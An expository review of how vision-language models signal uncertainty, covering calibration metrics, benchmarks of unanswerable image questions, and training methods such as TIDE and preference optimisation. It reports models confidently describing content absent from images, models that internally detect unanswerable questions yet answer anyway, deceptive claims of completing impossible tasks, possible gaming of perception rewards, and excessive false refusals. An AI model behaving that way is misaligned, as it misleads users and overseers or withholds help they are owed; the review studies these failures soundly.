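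The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Here the score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81 + 2 × 0.16 + 3 × 0.36)/10 = 0.225.

In selective prediction, the model answers only when its confidence reaches a threshold. Coverage is the share of questions it answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Plotting risk against coverage as the threshold changes gives the risk-coverage curve. The model in the example has a risk of 40% if it answers everything, and 20% if it answers only the five questions on which its confidence is 90%.

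Now compare it with a model that gives the same ten answers but claims to be 60% sure of every one.

| | 90% or 60% sure | Always 60% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0.15 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.225 | 0.24 |
| Risk at full coverage | 40% | 40% |
| Risk at half coverage | 20% | 40% (on average) |

The second model has the lower calibration error, even though its confidence doesn't help in deciding which answers to trust. The risk-coverage curve depends only on the order of the confidences, so it doesn't show whether they are too high or too low. If the first model's confidences were 50% and 20% instead of 90% and 60%, its curve would be the same. A paper that reports only one of these measures can hide a serious fault.

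Chandu and colleagues proposed a single score to cover both accuracy and confidence. It adds the model's stated confidence for a right answer and subtracts it for a wrong one. If the model has a chance p of being right and states a confidence c, its expected score is c(2p − 1), which is highest at c = 1 whenever p is above one half. The score therefore rewards exaggeration: a model that is right 60% of the time averages 0.12 if it always states 60% confidence, but 0.20 if it always states 100%. The Brier score avoids this problem because a model gets its best expected result by stating its true chance of being right.

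### Where a VLM's confidence comes from

Developers can obtain a confidence from a VLM in several ways. They can ask for a rating, read the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, sample several answers and see whether they agree, or ask the model for the probability that its own answer is true. Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, compared these methods on exam questions with diagrams and on questions about long documents. About half the questions were unanswerable because the researchers had masked, blurred or contradicted the evidence, or rewritten the question. These are the results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 553 exam questions:

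| Method | Answerable questions it got right | Unanswerable questions it declined |
|---|---|---|
| Never decline | 60.6% | 0% |
| Confidence rating from 1 to 5 | 60.7% | 5.5% |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 49.0% | 17.3% |
| Probability that its own answer is true | 29.3% | 84.9% |
| Reasoning about the evidence before answering | 64.3% | 62.8% |

Agreement among samples was no better than declining at random, since a model that randomly declined 17.3% of all questions would still get about 50% of the answerable ones right. Samples can agree on a wrong answer because a model can misread a diagram the same way ten times. The estimated probability that an answer was true was more informative. Using it lost half of the right answers, but randomly declining the same 84.9% of questions would leave only 9% of the answerable ones right. Token probabilities, available only for the open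 model Qwen2.5-VL-32B, were useless here because the best threshold declined everything. The thresholds were chosen using the test questions themselves, which inflates the results of the methods that use one.

The ratings worked better on documents, where asking for them brought out much of the doubt that GPT-5 otherwise left unstated. Without a rating, it declined 2.0% of the unanswerable questions. When it also rated its confidence, and ratings of 3 or lower counted as declining, it declined 58.6%, and its accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 62.9% to 61.7%.

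From a single confidence rating, the reader still can't tell whether to distrust what the model saw or what it concluded. *VL-Calibration* (2026) therefore has the model describe the image and state its confidence in that description, then reason and state its confidence in the reasoning. The method combines the two with the harmonic mean, 2ab/(a + b), so 30% confidence in the description and 90% in the reasoning give 45% confidence in the answer, compared with 60% for an ordinary average.

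Even when a model gives two confidence scores, the first may not reflect how well it saw the image. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) tested whether stated confidence depends on the description and reasoning that lead to an answer. The two-part method lowered calibration error but didn't make confidence follow those steps more closely, and the link was weakest for the visual part. This is a milder form of the problem with the model that always states 60% confidence. The scores can be right on average, but the reader can't use them to tell which descriptions to doubt.

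### Questions the picture can't answer

Some unanswerable visual questions come from people who need the answers. VizWiz (2018), by Danna Gurari and colleagues, collected more than 31,000 questions that blind people asked about photographs they took with their phones. More than a quarter were unanswerable, often because the photograph was blurred or did not show the object.

Other benchmarks create unanswerable questions by altering answerable ones. Miyai, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Unsolvable Problem Detection*, altered multiple-choice questions so that the right option was missing, the options were unrelated to the question, or the question didn't fit the picture. According to *Dr. No* (2026), UNK-VQA changes a noun or an attribute in the question, or alters the scene. *Dr. No* also describes dual accuracy, the strictest score in use, which gives credit only if a model answers the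 original question correctly and declines to answer the altered one.

Questions made this way can contain cues that they are unanswerable. He and Chen trained a small classifier on the text of Miyai and colleagues' questions, without the pictures, and it identified the ones with a missing option 99.8% of the time, possibly just by counting the options. It also scored 98% where the options didn't fit the question, but that is hardly a flaw, since the mismatch is meant to be visible in the text. On another benchmark, which blanks out table cells, a classifier that saw only the images was right 99.7% of the time. These results show that such cues exist, but not that an ordinary VLM uses them. The risk is greater for a model trained on such questions, because it could learn only to spot blank cells.

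In *MoHoBench*, Zhu, Duan and colleagues (2025) asked 28 models more than 12,000 unanswerable questions. The models declined to answer 21.3% of them on average, ranging from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B-Vision. The average is low partly because Zhu and colleagues kept only questions that at least three of five strong models had tried to answer. A third of the questions are also subjective or philosophical, such as whether a scene evokes the interconnectedness of living things, and a model that answers one of these thoughtfully isn't misreporting the picture.

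Zhu and colleagues also had GPT-4o rate, from 1 to 10, the reasons models gave for declining. Llama-3.2-90B-Vision declined most often and got the lowest rating for its reasons. Declining for a wrong or missing reason is a poor kind of honesty, since the user can't tell whether to send another photo or ask a different question.

### Declining without being asked to

He and Chen's own test, VAD-R, uses unedited photographs and gives the model no hint that it can decline. They discarded questions whose wording gave away the answer, until classifiers given only the question or only the picture did no better than chance. They had eleven models answer 300 questions, half of them unanswerable, then asked the same models to judge, yes or no, whether a viewer could reliably answer each question from the image.

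In this table, d′ and c are calculated from the judgments, with "unanswerable" counted as the "yes" response, so a negative c means a tendency to decline to answer.

| Model | Unanswerable, declined when simply asked | Unanswerable, rejected when judging | Answerable, rejected when judging | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.9% | 89.4% | 9.9% | 2.54 | +0.02 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.0% | 86.0% | 6.7% | 2.58 | +0.21 |
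| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 22.5% | 96.7% | 23.2% | 2.57 | −0.55 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14.6% | 98.7% | 61.6% | 1.93 | −1.26 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 rejected more of the unanswerable questions than the other three models did, but only because it rejected most of the answerable ones too. The other three were about equally good at telling the two kinds of question apart and differed mainly in how readily they rejected a question.

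Less willingness to decline doesn't by itself explain the low figures in the first column. When Gemini 3.8 Flash just answered, it declined 2.6% of the answerable questions. With a d′ of 2.57, a criterion strict enough to produce that rate would still lead it to decline about 73% of the unanswerable ones, but it declined 22.5%. The 73% is rough because the 2.6% is only about four questions, but the gap is too large to be due to chance. Asking models to judge seems to make them use information that they otherwise leave out of their answers.

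The activations contain information about whether a question is answerable even when nobody asks the model to judge this. In Qwen2.5-VL-3B, He and Chen found the direction that separated answerable from unanswerable questions while the model was judging answerability. The same direction separated them with an AUC of 0.90 when applied to the activations just before the model wrote an ordinary answer. If information counts as perceived when a probe can decode it at that position, many of this model's confident answers are dishonest, not merely mistaken.

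VAD-R warrants caution for two reasons. Qwen3.6-27B had to approve each unanswerable question before it entered the benchmark, so that model's score of 96.7% at rejecting these questions is partly circular. A person who checked 100 of the test questions also found six wrong annotations and one borderline case.

In *TRAPSBench*, Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni (2026) found a similar gap using pairs of videos from a physics simulator. Each pair has one video that shows where a ball ends up and one in which a wall hides the outcome or the video stops too early to tell. Other pairs keep the informative video but change the question to one that has no answer. They tested sixteen models with an ordinary prompt and again with a prompt that told them to say "I don't know" if the evidence was insufficient.

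| Model | Unanswerable, declined (ordinary prompt) | Unanswerable, declined (with permission) | Answerable, declined (with permission) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 30% | 83% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 10% | 57% | 1.4% |
| Qwen3-VL Instruct | 38% | 66% | 2.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 43% | 76% | 25.6% |

A user who asks where a ball will land wants a prediction, so a guess is a fair response if the model presents it as one. The models didn't present their answers as guesses. Pramono and colleagues examined about 100 unsupported answers from each of six models, and 87–99% of them described things that weren't in the video.

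The models declined flawed questions more often than questions whose visual evidence was missing. With the ordinary prompt, GPT-5 Pro declined 24% of questions with a false premise, such as a ball of a colour that didn't exist, but only 0.4% of questions about videos that ended too soon to show the answer. Madhusudhan and colleagues found the same pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Under a prompt that stressed the consequences of wrong answers, it declined 78.5% of questions they had rewritten to be impossible, but only 26.2% of those whose diagram they had masked or cropped.

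### What a refusal shows

If permission to decline can raise refusals from 10% to 57%, a refusal may come from the instruction and not from the picture. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with three small open models and 900 of the MoHoBench questions. An instruction to decline if the image lacked evidence raised refusals by 27 to 39 points when placed before the question. But for one of the models, InternVL3-2B, refusals rose by 41 points when the instruction was only to refuse questions that "should not be answered", with no mention of evidence. An instruction about dangerous requests also raised its refusals by 13 points, though all the questions were harmless.

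Moving the instruction about evidence from before the question to after it also changed the refusal rate, lowering it by about 8 points in two models and raising it by 15 in the third. The picture and the question stayed the same, so a refusal rate from a single prompt is a poor measure of how well a model recognizes missing evidence.

Even a correct refusal can be uninformative. He and Chen tried a method that detects unanswerable questions and makes the model begin its response with "Sorry, this question is unanswerable, because". With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the method chose correctly between answering and declining 81% of the time, but the model made up reasons for declining. Only 26% of its responses had both the right choice and the right content, meaning a correct answer or a correct account of what was missing, compared with 30% for the unaltered model.

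### Does scoring teach models to guess?

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models guess because training and evaluation reward it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with any nonzero chance p of being right therefore scores p points on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. If a wrong answer instead loses w points, a guess scores p − (1 − p)w on average, so guessing is worthwhile only when p is above w/(1 + w). With a penalty of 3 points, that threshold is 75%. Kalai and colleagues want developers to change how the leading benchmarks are scored, because adding a few more hallucination tests would leave most of the reward for guessing in place.

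Models with similar accuracy can differ widely in how often they answer wrongly instead of declining, as results that OpenAI published with GPT-5 show. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions without images, the older o4-mini was right on 24% and wrong on 75%, so it declined about 1%. gpt-5-thinking-mini was right on 22% and wrong on 26%, and declined about half. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but if each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, it averages −0.51 per question, compared with −0.04 for gpt-5-thinking-mini.

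This shows that the incentive exists, but not how much it affects the behaviour of any particular VLM. He and Chen suggest a related cause, that instruction training mostly rewards responses with content. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) offers some support. It tested 20 language models on 20 sets of questions, including many with unknown answers or false premises, and found that training for reasoning made models worse at declining, by 24% on average. But in *TRAPSBench*, reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash decline unanswerable questions more often, by 4 to 13 points, while Qwen3-VL's reasoning version wrote down doubts and then answered anyway. The effect probably depends on what each developer rewarded.

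OpenAI evaluated GPT-5 on AbstentionBench and reported that gpt-5-thinking declined 53% of the questions it should have declined, compared with 44% for o3. AbstentionBench is a text test, so this isn't evidence about images. The figure also measures only recall, so a model that declined every question would score 100%.

The main objection to rewarding refusals is that a model can look careful by declining too much, and a model that always declines is no use to a blind person who wants to know which tin is the soup. In *VisionTrap* (2025), LLaVA declined 96.7% of the unanswerable questions, the highest rate of the models tested, but it also called almost all the answerable ones unanswerable. Training can also make a model decline too often. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports false abstention on up to a quarter of valid images.

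To score a model, Pramono and colleagues take the share of unanswerable videos it declines, subtract the share of answerable videos it declines, and set any negative result to zero. They then multiply this by the model's accuracy on the answerable videos. A model that always or never declines scores zero. With the ordinary prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the best score, 0.292.

This score blocks both easy strategies, but it penalizes a model for declining when its own reading is weak. Suppose a model gets 60% of the answerable videos right and 40% wrong, and declines half of the unanswerable ones. It scores 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. If it instead declined the 40% because it recognized that it couldn't make them out, it would score 0.6 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.06, even though it would have replaced every wrong answer on the answerable videos with an honest one. The score drops because it treats "answerable"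 as a property of the video alone. Other benchmarks that pair answerable and unanswerable questions have a milder version of this problem, because they usually give no more credit for declining a question the model can't read than for answering it wrongly. A risk-coverage curve for the answerable questions would give that credit.

### Prompts that forbid doubt

None of these measures works if the prompt forbids the model to express doubt. For RadLE, Datta and colleagues told the models to output only the most specific diagnosis, on one line, without any "description, explanation, uncertainty statements, or additional text". They had good reasons, since one-line answers are easy to grade blind and a forced choice is a fair way to compare diagnostic skill.

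But the same prompt makes it impossible to tell whether the models were honest about their limits, because a model confident in a wrong diagnosis and one undecided between four would both output a single name. Even a model that ignored the prompt and declined to answer would not have scored higher, since the scoring did not penalize wrong diagnoses. The strict output rules in OpenAI's missing-image test had a similar effect.

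A small change to the test would make this behaviour measurable again. Each reader, human or model, could still give a one-line diagnosis but add a probability, with one code for an image that is missing or unreadable and another for an image that doesn't settle the diagnosis. The graders could score the diagnosis as before, and the probabilities could be used to calculate a Brier score and a risk-coverage curve for radiologists, trainees and models on the same cases.

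## Training a model to report what the image supports

A code for a missing image is useful only if models produce it, and ordinary training does little to teach them to. Developers can add training examples where the right response is to decline, reward a model for admitting a problem, or favour descriptions with fewer false claims. Each of these methods can lower an error rate, but it matters why the rate fell. The model may have become better at telling what the image supports, which raises d′. It may just need more evidence before it answers, which changes c. Or it may mention fewer things in its descriptions.

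### What ordinary training leaves open

Developers usually train a VLM on examples that each contain an image V, a question Q and an answer A. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which is the average of −log p(A | Q, V), where p is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With natural logarithms, the loss on an answer is 0 if the model gave it a probability of 1, and about 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01.

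Ahmed and colleagues worked out how much a model would lose by ignoring the image:

1. For any question and image, the average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each answer is correct. The loss that remains is the entropy H(A | Q, V), the uncertainty about the answer for someone who has both the question and the image.
2. A model that ignores the image must give the same probabilities whatever picture comes with the question. At best, it can match how often each answer is correct for that question across all pictures, which leaves a loss of H(A | Q).
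3. The difference, H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V), is the conditional mutual information I(A; V | Q). This is the information that the image adds for someone who already knows the question.

Suppose that 99% of the chickens in a training set show two legs and 1% show one, because the other is tucked up. A model that ignores the image and gives "two" a probability of 0.99 has an average loss of 0.056. A model that counts perfectly has a loss of zero, so using the image reduces the loss by only 0.056. If the question were about the colour of a car, and eight colours were equally common, using the image could reduce the loss by ln 8, or 2.08, about 37 times as much.

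A model that ignored every picture would do badly on the cars. But a model that uses the image for the cars and relies on expectation for the chickens has almost the lowest possible loss, and it would fail on a three-legged chicken much as real models do. Ahmed and colleagues claim only that the loss can't rule out a model that ignores images, not that ordinary training will produce one.

Five models answered 4,751 questions with and without the images, which gives a rough idea of how much the images add. The images raised average accuracy by about 1 point on MedXpertQA-MM and by 77 points on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents. However, a small gain can also mean that the models read the images badly, which is likely for difficult medical scans.

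Images that don't fit the question are a separate problem because ordinary training pairs every question with an image that fits it. Training never scores the response to a black rectangle, for example, so it never corrects a model that invents something instead of declining to answer. When Qwen2.5-VL-7B was given a black image and asked where the colon was most prominent, it answered the upper right quadrant.

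Ahmed and colleagues suggest that a model without a usable image averages its answers over the images that usually accompany the question:

p(a | q, no image) = Σᵥ p(a | q, v) × p̂(v | q)

Here p̂(v | q) is the probability the model assigns to image v given question q. If one kind of image dominates, the model answers as if it had received that kind of image. Image collections over-represent noteworthy cases, which might explain why Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed so many diseases from scans it never received. The formula is an assumption and doesn't follow from the loss, which puts no limits on how a model responds to inputs unlike its training examples.

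### Training on wrong images

Ahmed and colleagues' method, TIDE (Training with Informative-Divergence Evidence), has two stages. The first contrasts the right image with wrong ones. In the version they analyse, the model calculates the probability of the correct answer a with the right image v₀ and with K − 1 wrong ones, and the loss is:

−log [p(a | q, v₀) / Σₖ p(a | q, vₖ)]

A model that ignores the images gives the answer the same probability with every image. With five images, the fraction is 1/5 and the loss is ln 5, or about 1.61. A model that uses the images can achieve a lower loss whenever they carry information about the answer. If developers add this loss to the ordinary one, a model that ignores images can no longer have the lowest total loss.

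The researchers prove this result, but the proof doesn't apply to the contrast TIDE trains, which compares an internal summary of the question with a summary of each image and never uses the answer. They trained the contrast from the theorem only in an earlier experiment, where it lowered the mirage rate from 75.9% to 71.8%. Such a small effect isn't surprising, because ranking images against each other doesn't teach a model what to write when none of them fits.

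The second stage teaches the model to answer only when the image supports an answer. The model sees each training question with four images: the right one, a black one, a wrong one from the same domain (such as another chest X-ray) and a wrong one from a different domain. It is trained to give the correct answer for the right image, to say "I can't answer this question from this image because it is blank" for the black image, and to say that the image doesn't show what the question asks about for either wrong image. The 3,000 questions produce 12,000 examples, which train small matrices added to the language model.

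The test had 1,000 new questions from ten domains, including chest X-rays, pathology slides, documents and video frames, each with the same four kinds of image. The researchers applied one fixed recipe to 10 base models. They trained some of these more than once with different random seeds, for a total of 15 configurations. GPT-5.5 judged each response using a caption of the image the model actually received. A response to a black or wrong image counted as a mirage unless it pointed out the problem or described what the wrong image showed.

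Before training, the models produced mirages for 45.0–88.2% of the black and wrong images. After training, the rate was lower in every configuration, ranging from 2.9% to 18.1%. The true rates are probably lower, because the judge counted more responses as mirages than people did. In a smaller sample with human labels, the rate for Qwen2.5-VL-7B was 39.4% before training and 11.8% after, compared with the judge's 44.8% and 13.9%.

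The improvement extended to MMStar, a benchmark not used in training, where the mirage rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% while accuracy stayed the same. Leaving one domain at a time out of training made little difference to the results for that domain. Larger models produced fewer mirages even without special training. Qwen2.5-VL's rate was 45.0% at 7 billion parameters, 38.6% at 32 billion and 28.1% at 72 billion. TIDE lowered the two larger models' rates to about 10%.

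The next table shows how the choice of examples affected Qwen2.5-VL-7B on a smaller development set. These runs used only the second stage.

| Training examples | Mirages, black images | Mirages, same domain | Mirages, other domain | False abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4% | 37.2% | 24.6% | 1.6% |
| Right images only | 100% | 93.6% | 95.6% | 0% |
| Right and black images | 0% | 91.6% | 91.6% | 0% |
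| Right images, some with unanswerable questions | 91.2% | 72.0% | 68.8% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds of image | 0% | 17.0% | 1.4% | 22.2% |

The second row supports the researchers' account of why mirages arise. Further ordinary training raised accuracy on valid images from 49.0% to 56.2%, but it made nearly every response to a black or wrong image a mirage. This may be partly because the training answers were typically about three tokens long, too short to include a warning. Instructing the untrained model to answer directly also raised its mirage rate, from 44.7% to 89.9%.

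Teaching the model to decline in general wasn't enough either, as the fourth row shows. Training had to include the wrong images, though they didn't need to be especially deceptive. Two wrong images chosen at random worked as well as the deliberately chosen pairs.

### Better recognition or a stricter criterion?

The drawback of TIDE is false abstention. Across four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the trained model declined between 3.5% and 25.0% of questions with valid images, compared with 2.6% before training. One InternVL3-8B configuration had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it declined 44.3% of questions with valid images, and its accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

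We can separate d′ from c by counting an avoided mirage as a hit and a declined valid image as a false alarm. We calculate the d′ values here from the rates for the four Qwen2.5-VL-7B seeds.

| Image supplied | Mirage rate before | Mirage rate after (average) | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 4.0–4.2 |
| Wrong, other domain | 23.7% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.8–3.3 |
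| Wrong, same domain | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.3 | 1.7–2.2 |

For black images, the gain in discriminability is very large. The gain is probably in reporting, because probes on other VLMs could already distinguish black images from real ones almost perfectly. For wrong images from the same domain, there is no sign of a gain. The trained models avoided more of these mirages, but they also declined more valid images. The values before training are somewhat too high for wrong images, because the untrained model could avoid a mirage by describing the image it saw instead of declining. This could hide a small improvement, but a large one is unlikely.

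This is the most worrying case for a hospital, where a mix-up is likely to involve another patient's scan of the same kind. Even people found these cases hard to judge, with two annotators disagreeing about 46 of 140 responses to same-domain images but only 13 of 140 to black images.

The differences between seeds also came mostly from the criterion. Ahmed and colleagues added a constant to the logit of the first word of the decline sentences, which makes declining more or less likely. In one seed, this cut false abstention on the development set from 29.2% to 10.0%, while the mirage rate rose from 6.0% to 10.3%. The unadjusted mirage rates of two seeds differed by 8.1 points, but at equal rates of false abstention they differed by at most 2.7 points. A developer can therefore choose the criterion after training instead of accepting the one a seed produces.

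The contrast stage adds little, at least for this model. Used alone, it raised the mirage rate from 45.0% to 72.6%. In one seed on the development set, training with only the second stage gave a mirage rate of 6.1% and a false abstention rate of 22.2%, compared with 6.0% and 29.2% for both stages together.

TIDE also didn't make the model better at reading valid images. On HallusionBench, which uses paired questions to test whether answers depend on the image, accuracy was 56.2% before training and 56.7% after. But the model learned to decline questions about poor images as well as wrong ones. When the researchers heavily blurred valid images, the version trained only on the second stage declined 74.8% of the questions, up from 22.2% with clear images. Many of those refusals would be honest, since the blur also made most questions too hard for the untrained model.

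### Rewarding an honest admission

TIDE teaches fixed sentences for fixed situations. For GPT-5, OpenAI instead used reinforcement learning, in which a model generates responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. OpenAI gave gpt-5-thinking tasks that the model couldn't complete and rewarded it for admitting this. Some were coding tasks with an obstacle such as missing network access. For others, OpenAI disabled the browsing tool, made it return errors, or removed something the request depended on, such as an image.

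The model gave deceptive responses less often than o3 in several settings, including questions about missing charts. The rate fell from 61% to 11% when the browsing tool was broken and from 47% to 17% on impossible coding tasks. This range of tasks suggests that the model learned more than a stock phrase for one situation, although each test closely resembled part of the training.

None of these results shows whether discriminability improved. A model that always claimed the chart was missing would have a deception rate of zero on a test in which every chart is missing. OpenAI could settle this by asking the same questions with the charts included and counting how often the model wrongly says it can't see one.

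The later increase OpenAI reported for GPT-5.2, partly under strict output rules, shows that a learned admission can be fragile. TIDE held up better in a comparable test, in which an instruction to answer directly raised its mirage rate only from 13.9% to 15.6%. A sentence the model has practised thousands of times may be harder to suppress than a general tendency to admit problems, but the two tests used different models and instructions.

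### Rewards for what the model sees

A reward can also require the model to explain what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026), which uses text questions, rewards correct answers to answerable questions and, for unanswerable ones, rewards declining and identifying the missing information. The resulting 3-billion-parameter model declined unanswerable questions more often and still performed well on answerable ones, so it probably became better at telling them apart.

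*Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) applies a similar idea to images. The model has to locate an object from a description, such as "the dog on the left", and output "None" if nothing matches. The method adapts GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If the model never outputs "None", no sample can earn the reward for it, so the method adds "None" to the model's responses early in training. It also rewards accurate locations when the object is present, so that the model doesn't answer "None" too often. A later stage rewards explanations of how the description and the image differ.

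Rewarding correct answers both when an object is present and when it is absent is the right design for improving d′, the model's ability to tell the two cases apart. A model that only shifts its criterion gains reward on one kind of case and loses it on the other. But this design doesn't guarantee an improvement, because a model that can't distinguish the cases will settle on the criterion with the highest average reward for that mix of examples. If the object is absent in most of them, the model will learn to decline readily.

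*HumblePRM* (2026) grades perception separately from the answer, for requests whose safety may depend on what the image shows. Its reward model learns from 3,000 examples in which the response describes the image, judges how certain the evidence is, and then answers. Each step has its own right-or-wrong label. Calling a prop gun real is a perception error, even if the reasoning that follows is correct. If the response describes the gun accurately but draws an overconfident conclusion, the error is in calibration.

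With these labels, training can avoid rewarding a correct answer that is based on a false description. But the perception label applies to the text of the description, which may differ from what the model encodes. A model could learn to write descriptions that earn a high reward while basing its answer on something else.

### Preferring better descriptions

Preference training starts from pairs of responses, one better than the other. In 2023, Tianyu Yu and colleagues had people correct the false parts of VLMs' descriptions and trained a model to prefer the corrected versions, a method they called RLHF-V. Later methods mostly replaced the human corrections with cheaper sources of pairs, and many used a formula called direct preference optimization (DPO):

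loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))])

Here y⁺ is the better description and y⁻ the worse one, π is the probability under the model being trained, and π₀ is the probability under a frozen copy of the original model. σ is the function 1/(1 + exp(−x)), and β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls when the better description becomes more probable relative to the worse one. If the worse descriptions differ mainly by mentioning things that aren't there, training can lower the loss either by improving the model's perception or by making it mention fewer doubtful things.

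In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) measured how much of the improvement comes from saying less. The study compared LLaVA-1.5-7B with four publicly available preference-trained versions. HA-DPO made the worse descriptions by inserting hallucinations, CSR had the model score its own descriptions with help from CLIP, RLAIF-V used feedback from other open models, and CHAIR-DPO used the CHAIR score itself. Each model described 500 COCO photographs.

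| Model | False share of mentions (CHAIRᵢ) | Share of present objects named | Words per description | Different objects named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 |

All four trained models invented fewer objects but missed more real ones. None of their F1 scores, which combine both kinds of error, improved significantly. RLAIF-V's descriptions were slightly longer than the original model's but named a third fewer objects, so counting words would not have revealed the loss.

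To compare the models at equal coverage, Lee made the original model stop earlier by adding a constant to the logit of its end marker. Descriptions tend to become less reliable as they get longer, so stopping earlier reduces hallucination by itself. When the original model stopped early enough to name 68.4% of the objects, the same percentage as RLAIF-V, about 7.7% of its mentions were false. Stopping early accounted for 6.7 points of RLAIF-V's 11-point improvement, or 61%. The share was 77% for CHAIR-DPO and 86% for CSR. On a second set of 500 photographs, the shares for the three models were 58%, 61% and 74%, in the same order.

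Beyond what stopping early would achieve, discriminability improved by 4.3–5.0 points for RLAIF-V, 2.4–4.6 for CHAIR-DPO and 1.3–2.5 for CSR, with no measurable gain for HA-DPO. The results also depend on the photographs used. On AMBER's images, RLAIF-V's coverage hardly fell, and stopping early explained only 20% of its improvement but all of CSR's.

Lee lowered the score of the trained models' end markers to make them write more, but RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR recovered only 2–9% of the coverage they had lost. About 95% of the additional object mentions repeated something already in the description. Besides shortening descriptions, preference training therefore seems to change which objects the model tends to name, even though the original model could still name about half of the missed objects in the same photographs.

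The study covers versions of a single model from 2023, so newer systems may behave differently. But its method takes little compute, because one run of the original model with standard word-by-word decoding is enough to calculate the results for every earlier stopping point. Researchers who propose a training method for descriptions could easily add this comparison.

Preference training can also teach a model to decline. Suresh and colleagues trained three open models on 10,000 examples and tested them on the MoHoBench questions that images can't answer. Before training, the models declined 14–35% of these questions. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains directly on the desired responses, raised this to 88–95%. ORPO, which combines fine-tuning with preferences, raised it to 84–94%. Training on preferences alone usually had less effect. SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, reached 20–39%. DPO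 reached 89% in Qwen2.5-VL-7B but 40% and 31% in the two InternVL3 models.

High refusal rates came with responses that contained both a refusal and an attempted answer. After ORPO, these made up as much as 33% of InternVL3-2B's responses. A user who reads "I can't tell from this image" followed by a confident answer may well rely on the answer.

None of the trained models refused any of 176 requests to explain what an image shows, and accuracy on a general benchmark, MMMU, barely changed. These checks rule out a model that declines everything, but they are easier than the cases where a model is likely to abstain wrongly. Any clear photograph supports a general description. Matched pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions, like those in *TRAPSBench*, would be a better control. Without them, we can't tell how much of the rise in refusals reflects better recognition of missing evidence.

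### Selecting the data or the claims

Developers can also try to keep false descriptions out of the training data. Oh and Hwang (2026), in *Do Vision Encoders Truly Explain Object Hallucination?*, did this with CLIP's image-text matching scores. An ordinary score covers a whole caption, so one invented fork among many correct words hardly changes it. Their F-CLIPScore also scores each noun separately, and it identified hallucinated captions much more accurately than the ordinary score, without retraining. This suggests that the vision encoder often captures enough information to detect a false object, even when the whole-caption score doesn't reveal it.

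Filtering a VLM's training data with F-CLIPScore raised its accuracy on POPE by 4.9%. Removing captions that mention absent objects could improve discriminability by weakening the association between plates and forks. It could also make the model less likely to answer yes. Accuracy alone can't distinguish these effects. InstructBLIP's accuracy on POPE's adversarial questions was about 74%, and moving its criterion to neutral while keeping d′ at 1.64 would raise this by almost five points.

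A related statistical idea limits the share of false claims among those a model keeps, known as the false discovery rate. Liu, Tian and Xie (2026), in *Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, apply it to a model's output in a method called CORAL, which selects claims and does not retrain the model. They add random noise to the image to make one copy and subtract the same noise to make another. For each word, they measure how far its logit falls from the original image to each copy, and call the two differences Δ⁺ and Δ⁻. The word's score is:

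|Δ⁺ + Δ⁻| − |Δ⁺ − Δ⁻|

If "fork" depends on the image, both differences should be large and similar. With values of 2.0 and 1.6, the score is 3.6 − 0.4 = 3.2. If the differences are noise, such as 0.5 and −0.4, the score is 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8. Words without visual support should score above zero about as often as below it, so the number of words scoring below −s is an estimate of how many unsupported words score above s. If 20 words score above s and 2 score below −s, about 10% of the 20 are probably unsupported. CORAL picks the lowest threshold s at which this estimated share meets the target.

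The estimate assumes a symmetry that Liu and colleagues describe as approximate for VLMs. It is also coarse for a single photograph, because with four words above the threshold, one word below −s gives an estimate of 25%. More fundamentally, the score tests whether a word depends on the image, not whether the word is true. If a model mentions a fork because the photograph shows a plate of broccoli, noise that obscures the broccoli will lower the logit of "fork" in both copies, so "fork" can be counted as supported even though the photograph contains no fork.

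On adversarial POPE questions, CORAL lowered the average false discovery rate of three models from 9.7% to 7.6%. The models met the 10% target without CORAL, so this is a weak test of whether it controls the rate. Power, the share of real objects kept, changed more, rising from 53% to 87%. On random POPE questions, LLaVA-OneVision-7B's precision rose from 83% to 88% and its recall from 88% to 95%. Changing the threshold for answering "yes" normally raises one of these and lowers the other, so the figures indicate that the model became better at distinguishing present objects from absent ones. But removing claims can't increase the number of real objects reported, so CORAL must also have changed some "no" answers to "yes", which the selection rule doesn't explain.

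## Changing the output without retraining

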